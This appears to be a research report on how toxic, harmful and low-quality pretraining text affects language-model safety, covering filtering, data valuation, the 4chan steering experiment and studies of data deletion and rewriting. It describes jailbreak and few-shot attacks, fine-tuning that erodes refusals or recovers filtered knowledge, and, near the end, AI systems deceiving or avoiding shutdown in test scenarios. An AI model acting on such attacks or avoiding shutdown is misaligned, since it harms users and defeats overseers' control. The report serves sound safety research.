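# Measuring what toxic and low-quality training text contributes to the safety of language models

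## What would it mean for objectionable text to have safety value?

Large language models learn from text, most of it gathered from the web. The web contains hate speech, instructions for committing crimes and a lot of garbled writing, which developers usually filter out before training. "Objectionable text" here means everything these filters target: toxic text (hateful or abusive), harmful text (describing harm or helping someone do it) and low-quality text.

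Objectionable text has safety value if a finished model is safer when trained with it than without it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes at least one set of experiments in which this happened. Small models trained partly on posts from the forum 4chan wrote more toxic text than cleanly trained ones at first, but less of it after a correction. If that result holds more widely, filtering out toxic text could make some finished models less safe, even though it makes the raw models less abusive. Data valuation, a family of methods for working out what a piece of training data contributes to a model, might be able to measure this safety value. But the same text also changes what the model knows and how well it writes, and a useful measure would have to separate those changes from the effect on safety.

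### From raw text to finished model

Developers build a model in stages, and the puzzle depends on how the early stages differ from the late ones. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence gives an unusually complete account of this process in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on a family of six open models.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model starts as a huge set of untrained numbers called parameters. It repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens a little more probable. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens this way, then on about 1.9 trillion more from more carefully chosen text, with the same objective. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. At this point the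 model continues any text in the style of its sources, whether the text is a recipe or a string of insults.

Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to shape behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model demonstrations, each a prompt with a good answer, and train it to reproduce the answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how models keep learning across stages, describes two ways to use these pairs. The older way trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score) to push the language model towards high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative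 to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning can also work without human preferences. For the largest K2-Horizon model, an automatic checker scored the outcomes of tasks such as searching or using tools.

Steering corrects a model's behavior without changing its parameters. As a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train a simple classifier to tell toxic text from harmless text using these activations, which gives them a direction associated with toxicity. They then shift the activations in the opposite direction while the model writes. Li and colleagues applied this shift at three strengths to 30 of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Stronger shifts removed more toxicity but also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

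Steering is the easiest way to see why the raw text might matter. The method needs a direction in the model's activations that represents toxicity and little else. Li and colleagues propose that a model trained on almost no abusive text may lack such a direction, so steering it away from toxicity also disturbs unrelated concepts that share the same activations.

### Scoring toxicity and refusal

Claims that one model is "safer" than another usually rest on one of two kinds of test. The first measures how much abusive text a model writes. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for this test in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They split 100,000 sentences from the web in half, gave each first half to a model and collected 25 continuations of each. A classifier called Perspective API then scored every continuation from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that a reader would find it toxic,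 meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. A score of 0.5 or more counts as toxic. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the harmless openings and 88% of the toxic ones.

The classifier, Perspective, is itself a source of error. Three of the researchers rated 100 GPT-2 passages by hand and agreed with it on 80% of them. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Later studies will have to use another scorer, and their figures will not be exactly comparable with the older ones.

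The second kind of test measures refusal. The tester sends a model a fixed list of harmful requests, some plain and some disguised (jailbreaks), and a judge decides whether each answer complies. The attack success rate is the share of requests the model complies with. In the evaluation of *K2-Horizon*, the judge was another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which graded 16,458 answers from each model across 88 tasks. It had to identify what harmful content an answer contained before comparing it with the request. This order guards against two common mistakes: marking a refusal as harmful because the question was sensitive, and marking a harmful answer as safe because it opened with a disclaimer.

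Neither kind of score means much on its own, because a model that produces gibberish writes no insults and one that refuses every request never helps a criminal. The K2 Team therefore also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its older model, K2-V2, scored higher than the largest K2-Horizon model on resisting jailbreaks (0.967 against 0.918) but lower on answering the harmless requests (0.637 against 0.800). Averaged over all the tasks, both models scored 0.901.

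### Toxic, harmful and low-quality text

Toxic, harmful and low-quality text overlap, but they are different things and different filters catch them.

Developers filter out toxic text, such as a post that calls an ethnic group vermin, in several ways. The oldest is a word list. C4, a widely used web collection, excludes every page that contains any word from a public list of obscenities, regardless of how the word was used. Toxicity classifiers instead learn from hand-labelled examples to score a whole passage, and the developer picks a cut-off. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) applied the Perspective classifier to C4 and found that a cut-off of 0.95 kept 98% of the data, while 0.3 kept only 61%. Other developers remove a fixed share of documents, regardless of how toxic the corpus is. For the multilingual model *Apertus* (2025), this was the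 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language.

Harmful text can be civil. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, quote a web page that tells readers to switch off their antivirus software and firewall after downloading a cracked program. The passage contains no rude words, so a word list would not catch it. The researchers also took 257,210 sentences that had passed four common filters and ran them through three guardrails, which are models that screen text for danger when a system is in use. Each guardrail marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of the sentences as unsafe, often for breaches of privacy or copyright or for non-violent crime. Guardrails make mistakes, so these figures are not counts of real dangers, but they suggest that a corpus "filtered for toxicity" may still contain a lot of harmful text. Some developers also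 use website blacklists or their own safety policies, which they seldom explain in detail.

Low-quality text is the vaguest category. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, lists factual errors, bad grammar and chaotic formatting as signs of it, but notes that researchers have no agreed definition of data quality. A page from a badly scanned book, with half its letters misread, is a clear case. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, removed such pages with a simple model of word frequencies and used separate toxicity classifiers for abuse. For ordinary web pages, developers more often train a quality classifier, which scores a page by its resemblance to sources they already trust, such as Wikipedia. The K2 Team scored each page with three classifiers, kept the best score, and sorted 6.75 trillion tokens into five tiers.

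Quality filters can remove far more text than toxicity filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on web text that mentions named people. Each of the three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of the sentences, while one quality filter removed between a third and 45%, depending on the group of people mentioned. The researchers also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers increasingly do not publish their filtering scripts and results. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude, did not mention filtering for harm.

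Removing toxic text has different effects from removing low-quality text, so the two should be considered separately. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered text. A light quality filter on C4 raised average question-answering performance by 2.5% but also made the models more likely to write toxic text. A toxicity filter with a threshold of 0.5 reduced toxic writing but lowered question-answering performance by 2.0%, though part of that drop may simply reflect the loss of a quarter of the data. Highly toxic documents tended to score better on quality than the rest, partly because books contain both careful prose and strong language. The benefit of quality filters may also not last. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), unfiltered web text eventually beats the filtered versions, given a large enough model and enough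 training steps.

### Capability and controllability

Longpre and colleagues measured how toxic their models were without any safety training. Safety value, as the puzzle uses the term, concerns what happens after such training, and assessing it requires two separate measures.

Capability is how well a model performs tasks or predicts text, regardless of whether it behaves well. Researchers measure it with exams and benchmarks, or with the model's average error in predicting the next token, called the loss. Controllability is how far a given post-training procedure moves a model towards the behaviour the developer wants, for a given reduction in capability. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for systems that reliably show specified behaviours and avoid undesirable ones. The narrower definition is useful because researchers can test it by running the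 same procedure on two models and comparing the results.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. A developer trains three models. The first uses a base collection of text, the second adds an archive of hacking tutorials, and the third adds an abusive forum. All three then go through identical safety training, which reduces each model's capability by the same small amount.

| Training text | Programming tasks solved, out of 100 | Unsafe replies after safety training, out of 100 |
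|---|---|---|
| Base collection | 50 | 15 |
| Base plus hacking tutorials | 56 | 25 |
| Base plus abusive forum | 49 | 5 |

The tutorials raise capability and lower controllability. The model programs better, but it gives more unsafe replies after the same safety training. The forum has the opposite effects. A developer who looked only at the middle column would buy the tutorials and discard the forum.

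The last column gives the final level rather than the size of the improvement, because a model can improve more than another and still end up less safe. Suppose the forum model had gone from 60 unsafe replies to 30, while the base model went from 40 to 15. The forum model would have improved by 30 and the base model by 25, but the forum model would still give more unsafe replies.

### What would the model be like without this text?

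Data valuation starts from a counterfactual question. *Under the Influence* (2026) poses it for a single text: how would the model's behaviour change if developers removed that text and trained the model again? One can ask the same about a source, meaning any body of text valued as a unit, such as a forum or a publisher's archive.

The most direct way to measure a text's safety value is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every text is impractical. The K2 Team annotated 7.75 billion web documents, and testing them one at a time would take 7.75 billion training runs. Influence scores avoid this retraining by using the same gradients that adjust a model during training to estimate how a small change in one text's weight would change a chosen behaviour. *Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied Shapley values, a concept from game theory, to training data. A source's Shapley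 value is its average contribution over all the orders in which a developer could have added the sources.

Both methods require first choosing what counts as a better model, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. In the invented example, a Shapley calculation would give the forum a negative value if it were based on programming tasks, but a positive value if it were based on unsafe replies after safety training. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes the aim of the field as finding which training data drive specific behaviours, and that aim is not limited to exam performance. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that the retraining test can miss a small counterfactual effect, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data can differ.

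### Who needs the answer

Developers need a measure of safety value because they choose data mainly by capability. The K2 Team selected its mix of sources by predicted benchmark scores and checked the models for safety at the end. Small trials were misleading even about capability: the team predicted that the mix that did best in models of 1.5 billion parameters would do worst of three at 32 billion. If safety value also changes with model size, a small experiment on text from a forum may not show how that text would affect the safety of the model a company sells.

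Rights holders have money at stake. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) suggest using Shapley values to share profits among the people who supplied the data. If payments depend on a score that measures only capability, they won't reward the owner of an abusive forum for any help its text gives to safety training, or charge the owner of hacking tutorials for making that training harder. Owners who withhold their text also change the finished model, perhaps in ways nobody has put a price on.

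The people whose writing the filters remove mostly have no say in these negotiations. Filters remove text based on words and scores, and Stranisci and colleagues found that one common word list flags sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people. Measuring the safety value of such text could give these groups a practical argument for keeping their writing in the data, but it could also give developers a reason to leave it out.

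## Does toxic pretraining text make a model easier to control?

The main evidence that toxic pretraining text can make a model easier to control is the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues. Earlier research had suggested that safety training bypasses a model's mechanisms for writing toxic text without removing them. Li and colleagues reasoned that if these mechanisms survive anyway, a model might as well learn toxicity thoroughly during pretraining, so that post-training has something distinct to suppress.

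### How concepts come to overlap

Their argument depends on how a network stores concepts. Many researchers think of a concept as a direction in the space of a model's activations, and the further the activations point that way, the more strongly the concept is present. A space with M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that represents more than M concepts uses directions that overlap. Pushing the activations along one direction then also moves them along the directions that overlap with it.

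Li and colleagues measure this overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, written as a vector of length one, then its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

The product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. A feature at right angles to all the others has an entanglement of 0, and a feature on the same line as another has an entanglement of 1. The formula ignores the sign because opposite directions are also entangled, since pushing one concept down pushes its opposite up.

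If three features in a plane lie on lines 60 degrees apart, each has an entanglement of cos 60°, or 0.5. If two of them move to within 20 degrees of each other, the third can lie 80 degrees from both. Its entanglement then drops to 0.17, while theirs rises to 0.94. The third concept becomes easier to edit on its own, but the other two become harder.

To find out what determines how much space a model gives each concept, Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers (the type of network behind language models) on artificial sequences. Three generators each cycled through the same four symbols in a different order, producing 12 distinct sequences that the researchers treated as features. The model's residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, had only four dimensions. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the largest entanglement can't fall below √((12 − 4)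 / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43.

The researchers then made one generator rare and varied how much data it contributed, training ten models for each amount. Features from the two common generators had an average entanglement of around 0.8. Features from the rare generator were more entangled than that when it contributed the least data, and their entanglement dropped towards the same level as its data increased. By analogy, toxicity should be heavily entangled in a model trained on filtered web text.

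### The 4chan models

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of clean text from C4 and toxic text from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. They trained two models with different random seeds at each proportion. They considered 25% far more than anyone should use, but included it to make sure that the best proportion fell within the range.

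The raw models got steadily better at recognising toxicity as the share of 4chan text in their pretraining data rose. The test was ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements whose toxic examples target 13 demographic groups. The models' average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks of general ability hardly changed, from 0.52 with no 4chan text to 0.51 with 25%.

The researchers also fitted probes, the simple classifiers that supply the directions for steering, to the models' attention heads. They fitted one probe to each of the 384 heads, using 8,960 ToxiGen texts, and tested it on a fifth of them. The probes were about 0.9 percentage points more accurate on average in the 25% model than in the clean one. The difference is small, but steering uses only the 30 best heads, and the 25% model had more heads with unusually high accuracy. Li and colleagues also listed the 50 vocabulary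 items closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic items for the clean model and 11 for the 25% model.

### Toxicity after correction

The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. They used a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased output, steering at three strengths, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on general instruction data, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a general preference dataset. Each model continued 3,000 openings from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers scored these continuations with Perspective, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

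| Correction | ToxiGen, clean model | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean model | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
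| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |

The 10% model was clearly more toxic than the other model without correction, but it was less toxic after every correction, on both sets of openings. Its advantage ranged from under two points on ToxiGen after SFT to about twenty after weak steering.

Li and colleagues also compared their approach with two methods that label each pretraining text for toxicity and then prompt the finished model for text with a harmless label. These methods scored 22.02 and 18.99 on ToxiGen, against 16.25 for the weakly steered 10% model, which also predicted ordinary text slightly better. On 200 harmful requests, strong steering reduced the attack success rate to 38.5% in the 10% model and 46% in the clean one, a difference that could be due to chance.

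Adding 4chan text helped only up to a point. After DPO, the ToxiGen score fell from 38.86 for the clean model, which had no 4chan text, to 33.91 at 5%, 27.45 at 10% and 26.88 at 15%, then rose to 29.34 at 20%. Steered models were least toxic at 10% and grew more toxic beyond it, though they remained less toxic than the clean model. The researchers chose 10% for their main comparison because it gave the lowest steered score, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should. But the benefit doesn't depend on that choice, since after DPO the models with 5% to 20% 4chan text were all less toxic than the clean model on both sets.

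The upturn is hard to reconcile with the explanation, because recognition of toxicity kept improving up to 25% toxic text, while control peaked somewhere around 10 to 15%. A model can therefore get better at telling toxic text from harmless text without getting easier to control. The probe comparison can't show at what proportion of toxic text the two diverge, because it covered only the clean model and the 25% model.

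### What filtering had already shown

Longpre and colleagues had found part of this pattern two years earlier by removing toxic text from pretraining data instead of adding it. They fine-tuned each of their filtered models to detect toxic language and tested it on three datasets. The models with the most heavily filtered pretraining data did worst. The best detector on every dataset was a model pretrained on data that had passed through an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

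Filtering out toxic text also reduced general ability somewhat. The strictest toxicity filter lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7%, while the inverse filter raised it by 1.7%. The smaller amount of data may explain part of the loss, but the quality filters that Longpre and colleagues tested suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. A quality filter that kept 73% of C4 raised performance by 1.2%, whereas the toxicity filter that kept about as much lowered it.

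A cleaner test would compare removing toxic text with removing the same amount of harmless text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) did this with small models trained on a small corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences made the models much less biased and slightly worse at their tasks. Removing an equal number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much. The performance loss in that corpus therefore came from losing text of any kind, which may also explain some of the loss that Longpre and colleagues measured.

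Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. Models trained without books wrote less toxic text and were worse at detecting it, as were models trained without OpenWeb, a collection of web pages. Removing the social media portion, about 1% of the data, made almost no difference to either measure. A source's reputation therefore doesn't necessarily indicate how much a model learns about abuse from it.

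None of this work measured how easy the models were to control. The models had either no further training or training for one specific task, so the results show only that toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity. Li and colleagues confirmed this, but only their experiment supports the further claim that toxic text makes a model easier to correct.

### Would it work in a larger model?

The Olmo models were tiny by current standards. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in its first stage, about 750 times as many as the clean Olmo model. Scale matters here partly because nobody knows whether the benefit depends on the share of toxic text or the amount. The 10% model trained on roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan posts. That is about 0.013% of 15.1 trillion tokens, a share of toxic text that an ordinary filter could easily miss. If the amount matters, large filtered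 corpora may already contain enough toxic text, and adding more would achieve little. If the share matters, matching the 10% model in a corpus that size would take about 1.5 trillion tokens of toxic text. Neither the toy experiment nor the 4chan models can separate the two explanations, because share and amount rose together in both.

Models given more 4chan text were also trained on more text in total. Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts only on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%, so the extra text is unlikely to have made the 10% model much more capable, but it could still have affected how the model responded to correction. Besides being more abusive, 4chan posts are shorter, more informal and more conversational than C4 pages, and a model trained on a lot of conversation may respond better to prompts or preference training. The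 experiment had no models trained with the same amount of polite forum discussion in place of the 4chan posts, which would have tested this.

The measurements were narrow as well. Perspective scored all the outputs, so any blind spot in that classifier affects every row of the table. The researchers fitted their probes on ToxiGen, which makes RealToxicityPrompts the harder test. On that test, the advantage under weak steering was under five points instead of twenty. Apart from the 200 harmful requests, the experiment tested only whether models write abuse, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of harmful text.

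After SFT, the most widely used of these corrections, the 10% model had only a small advantage over the clean model. Fine-tuning lowered the 10% model's ToxiGen score by 11.9 points and the clean model's by 2.1, but the 10% model started so much higher that it finished only 1.65 points lower. With two seeds per dose and no margins of error for these figures, a gap of that size could be noise, but the models at all four doses tested with SFT did slightly better than the clean model.

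Steering gave the largest gains on ToxiGen, but developers have less reason to use it. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that steering vectors did poorly against simple prompts and fine-tuning on AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of controlling models. The DPO result is probably the most important one for a company deciding what to put in its pretraining data. DPO, a standard way to train on preferences, left the 10% model 11 points less toxic on ToxiGen and almost 17 points less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

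Developers may also be able to make a model steerable without adding abusive text to its training data. Castillo and colleagues gave their model a separate input channel that describes what the next stretch of text will contain. The model learns to rely on this channel during pretraining, and nothing in the text itself can overwrite it. A developer can then steer the model by changing the description. The 3-billion-parameter version responded more strongly to these changes than comparable open models did to prompts or steering vectors. Its pretraining text came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. If this method works well for toxicity, text from a forum like 4chan would lose much of its value for safety, because developers could get the same benefit without it.

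### Attempts at replication

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 4chan experiment on larger models. The nearest later test is in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, where Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For some models, they removed whole medical documents from the training text. For others, they filtered individual tokens, either replacing medical words with a blank marker or leaving them visible but not training the model to predict them.

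Rathi and Radford then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. Their reading of Li and colleagues implied that the filtered models would struggle with this. The model trained with whole documents removed did struggle, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. But the model trained with medical words blanked out refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The model that saw medical words but was not trained to predict them performed slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

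The results don't contradict the 4chan experiment, because medical knowledge and abuse pose different problems. A model with no medical training can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford point out that this doesn't work for toxicity, since the model will have seen the same words in harmless sentences and has to judge how a sentence uses them. Their probes fit this account. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text, which takes little medical knowledge, almost as well as the unfiltered model could. They had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, which takes more.

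This suggests that the benefit of training on objectionable text depends on what the developer wants the model to do. A model may need very little exposure to a subject it only has to refuse to discuss, but it probably needs more if it has to discuss immigration without becoming abusive or quote a slur in a history lesson. The filtering method also matters, since both methods removed medical text but only one made refusal training harder.

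### Is superposition the reason?

Li and colleagues explain their result by proposing that toxic text makes the model's representation of toxicity overlap less with its other features. Several researchers have since questioned how much this overlap, called superposition, occurs in models. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. That evidence came from individual units in a network, called neurons, that seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames flaws in the old network's design and weak tools for studying it. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function.

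Other work is consistent with this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to that essay, found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

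Even if most neurons are this tidy, a concept may still be spread over many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate but has not yet done so.

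Li and colleagues measured entanglement in the residual stream of the toy model and steered the attention heads of the Olmo models, but they did not study neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical model compresses concepts into overlapping directions in its residual stream, where space is limited, but not in its neurons. If that is right, the new findings about neurons do not undermine the toy experiment.

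A more basic weakness is that Li and colleagues never measured entanglement in the Olmo models. The formula requires the directions of the other concepts, and nobody has a full list of those for a real language model. The probes show that toxic and harmless text became easier to separate, but not that toxicity overlaps less with other concepts. The side effects of steering offer an indirect check, because steering against a less entangled toxicity direction should do less damage to ordinary writing. But strong steering raised the error in predicting ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 10% model, and only from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean one. This doesn't support the superposition account, though the comparison is rough because the same strength setting may shift the activations further in one model than in the other. At a similar error, the 10% model was also still less toxic on ToxiGen.

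Steering may not act on a single concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. Weak and strong steering in the 4chan models may therefore have different kinds of effects, and a drop in toxicity doesn't prove that the researchers had found the direction the model itself uses to represent toxicity.

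Cammarata's work suggests another explanation. He trained image models of very different sizes and found that the smaller ones used broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things in one neuron. For example, a smaller model had one neuron for all cars where a larger model had separate neurons for different kinds. Something similar might happen when a language model has little data on a subject. A model that has read almost no abuse might lump it together with anger, slang and any mention of minorities, while one that has read a lot of 4chan might learn to tell them apart. Learning this distinction would also make toxicity easier to remove, even if superposition played no role.

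The two explanations predict different side effects. If unrelated concepts share the toxicity direction, steering a clean model should damage its writing on subjects unrelated to abuse, such as cooking or algebra. If the model has only a broad category, the damage should fall mainly on related writing: heated arguments, slang, or harmless discussion of the groups that abusers target. Li and colleagues reported only an average error over ordinary web text, which doesn't show which kind of writing was damaged. It might also help to look for toxicity neurons in the clean and 10% models and see what else each one affects, since Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods do.

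## When does removing harmful text make a model safer?

Developers who filter training data for safety usually delete the text they flag. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical routine for a new language model, in which developers remove sexual content and personal data before pretraining and train the model for safety afterwards. Whether deletion helps seems to depend on what the text would have taught the model and on what replaces it.

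### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared deleting harmful text with several ways of reusing it, in models of 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored each web page for danger from 0 to 5, and the higher score counted. Pages that scored 0 stayed as they were. A language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 to explain the harm and frame it critically. This report calls the rewritten pages recontextualised text. One original page described a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and noted that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it.

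The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into web-style articles about ethics, which they called moral education.

All the models went through the same safety tuning, after which they complied with almost no harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Harmless training of this kind often causes refusal erosion, where a model starts complying with requests it used to refuse. The attack success rates below were measured after the maths training.

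| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Average on nine capability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | not reported |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Deleting the harmful pages made the model slightly less safe than leaving them in. The safety gains that followed all came from rewritten versions of those pages. Capability barely changed, so a valuation based on capability benchmarks would have given the harmful pages almost no value, whether raw or rewritten.

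Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten text, although Maini and colleagues write that moral education brought the largest gain. These figures aren't quite comparable, because each addition came on top of the earlier ones. Moral education might have lowered the rate more if it had come first. Three additions can be combined in eight ways, and the experiment covered four, so calculating a Shapley value for each addition would require four more pretraining runs.

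The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is also hard to attribute to the loss of harmful text alone. The researchers set their filter to miss as little harm as possible, so it flagged many harmless pages too, and some of the lost safety may come from losing harmless discussion of sensitive subjects. They also didn't train a model on refusals and moral lessons written from scratch, which might have improved safety as much as the ones made from harmful web pages.

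Finally, the researchers inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful text, at a rate of 5% of the text's length, so that the model learned to associate the tag with harm. As the trained model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam can look one token ahead and discard the half of the candidate continuations most likely to be followed by the tag. The attack success rate fell to about 8% when the researchers used tags in pretraining, compared with about 30% when they used them only in fine-tuning.

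### Removing dangerous knowledge

Deletion worked much better in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which aimed for a model that knew little about biological weapons and would stay that way even if someone retrained it. Resistance to retraining matters most for open-weight models, because users can download the parameters and change them.

The study pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A language model first compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 biology documents. The stronger of two filters then deleted any document containing at least two of the terms, removing 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage. In the final stage, the weaker filter sent suspect documents to a classifier, which kept about half of them.

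The test was WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers set aside the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones about 34%, where guessing would give 25%. When each answer was scored separately, without showing the model the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had little effect on general ability. The model with the weaker filter scored 44.7% on MMLU, against 45.7% for the unfiltered model, and did slightly better than the unfiltered model on two tests of common sense.

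The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. This resistance lasted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as that of models protected by existing post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes text on a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

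O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good text to train on than running 10,000 steps, since an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. The protection also fails if the model is given the missing information. The filtered models answered well when shown a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up what was filtered out of its training data.

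The researchers also tried to replace the missing text by mixing false versions of the biology documents into the last stage of pretraining. This did not convincingly improve the protection, and it often raised the filtered models' exam scores. The models may have learned enough vocabulary from even the false biology to guess better.

Filtering out knowledge may work better in larger models. When Rathi and Radford removed medical words from pretraining, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole medical documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold reduction in computing power. Both effects grew with model size, though the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

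### Knowledge and disposition

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that their result seemed to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues and the 4chan experiment, and proposed an explanation. Knowledge, such as how to modify a virus, is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily work out their contents. A disposition (they call it a propensity) is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as being abusive or trying to help with any request. It requires no precise information, and a model could pick it up from almost any text. They suspect that filtering can block knowledge, but that a model may need examples of bad behaviour in its training text to resist it.

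To test the idea, the researchers attacked two of the models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on raw text and one on filtered text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Both models were small, and the researchers warn against assuming that larger ones would behave the same way.

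The two teams also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to factual questions, while Maini and colleagues counted compliance with harmful requests. A model that has never read about pathogens might agree to help make one and then produce nonsense. It would appear safe on a knowledge test but could still fail a refusal test. The difference in tests may therefore explain part of the apparent conflict. Running both tests on both kinds of filtered model would help show how much, but the biology models had no chat training, so a refusal test would have revealed little about them.

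### Adding accounts of good behaviour

If a model can pick up a disposition from almost any training text, adding good examples may work better than deleting bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text about AI. The web contains many stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them might learn that AI assistants behave this way.

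The researchers pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on four versions of the same corpus. One was unfiltered. Another had most discussion of AI removed, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent machines and creatures. The remaining two kept everything and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly in one version and well in the other. The researchers then tested each model on thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown.

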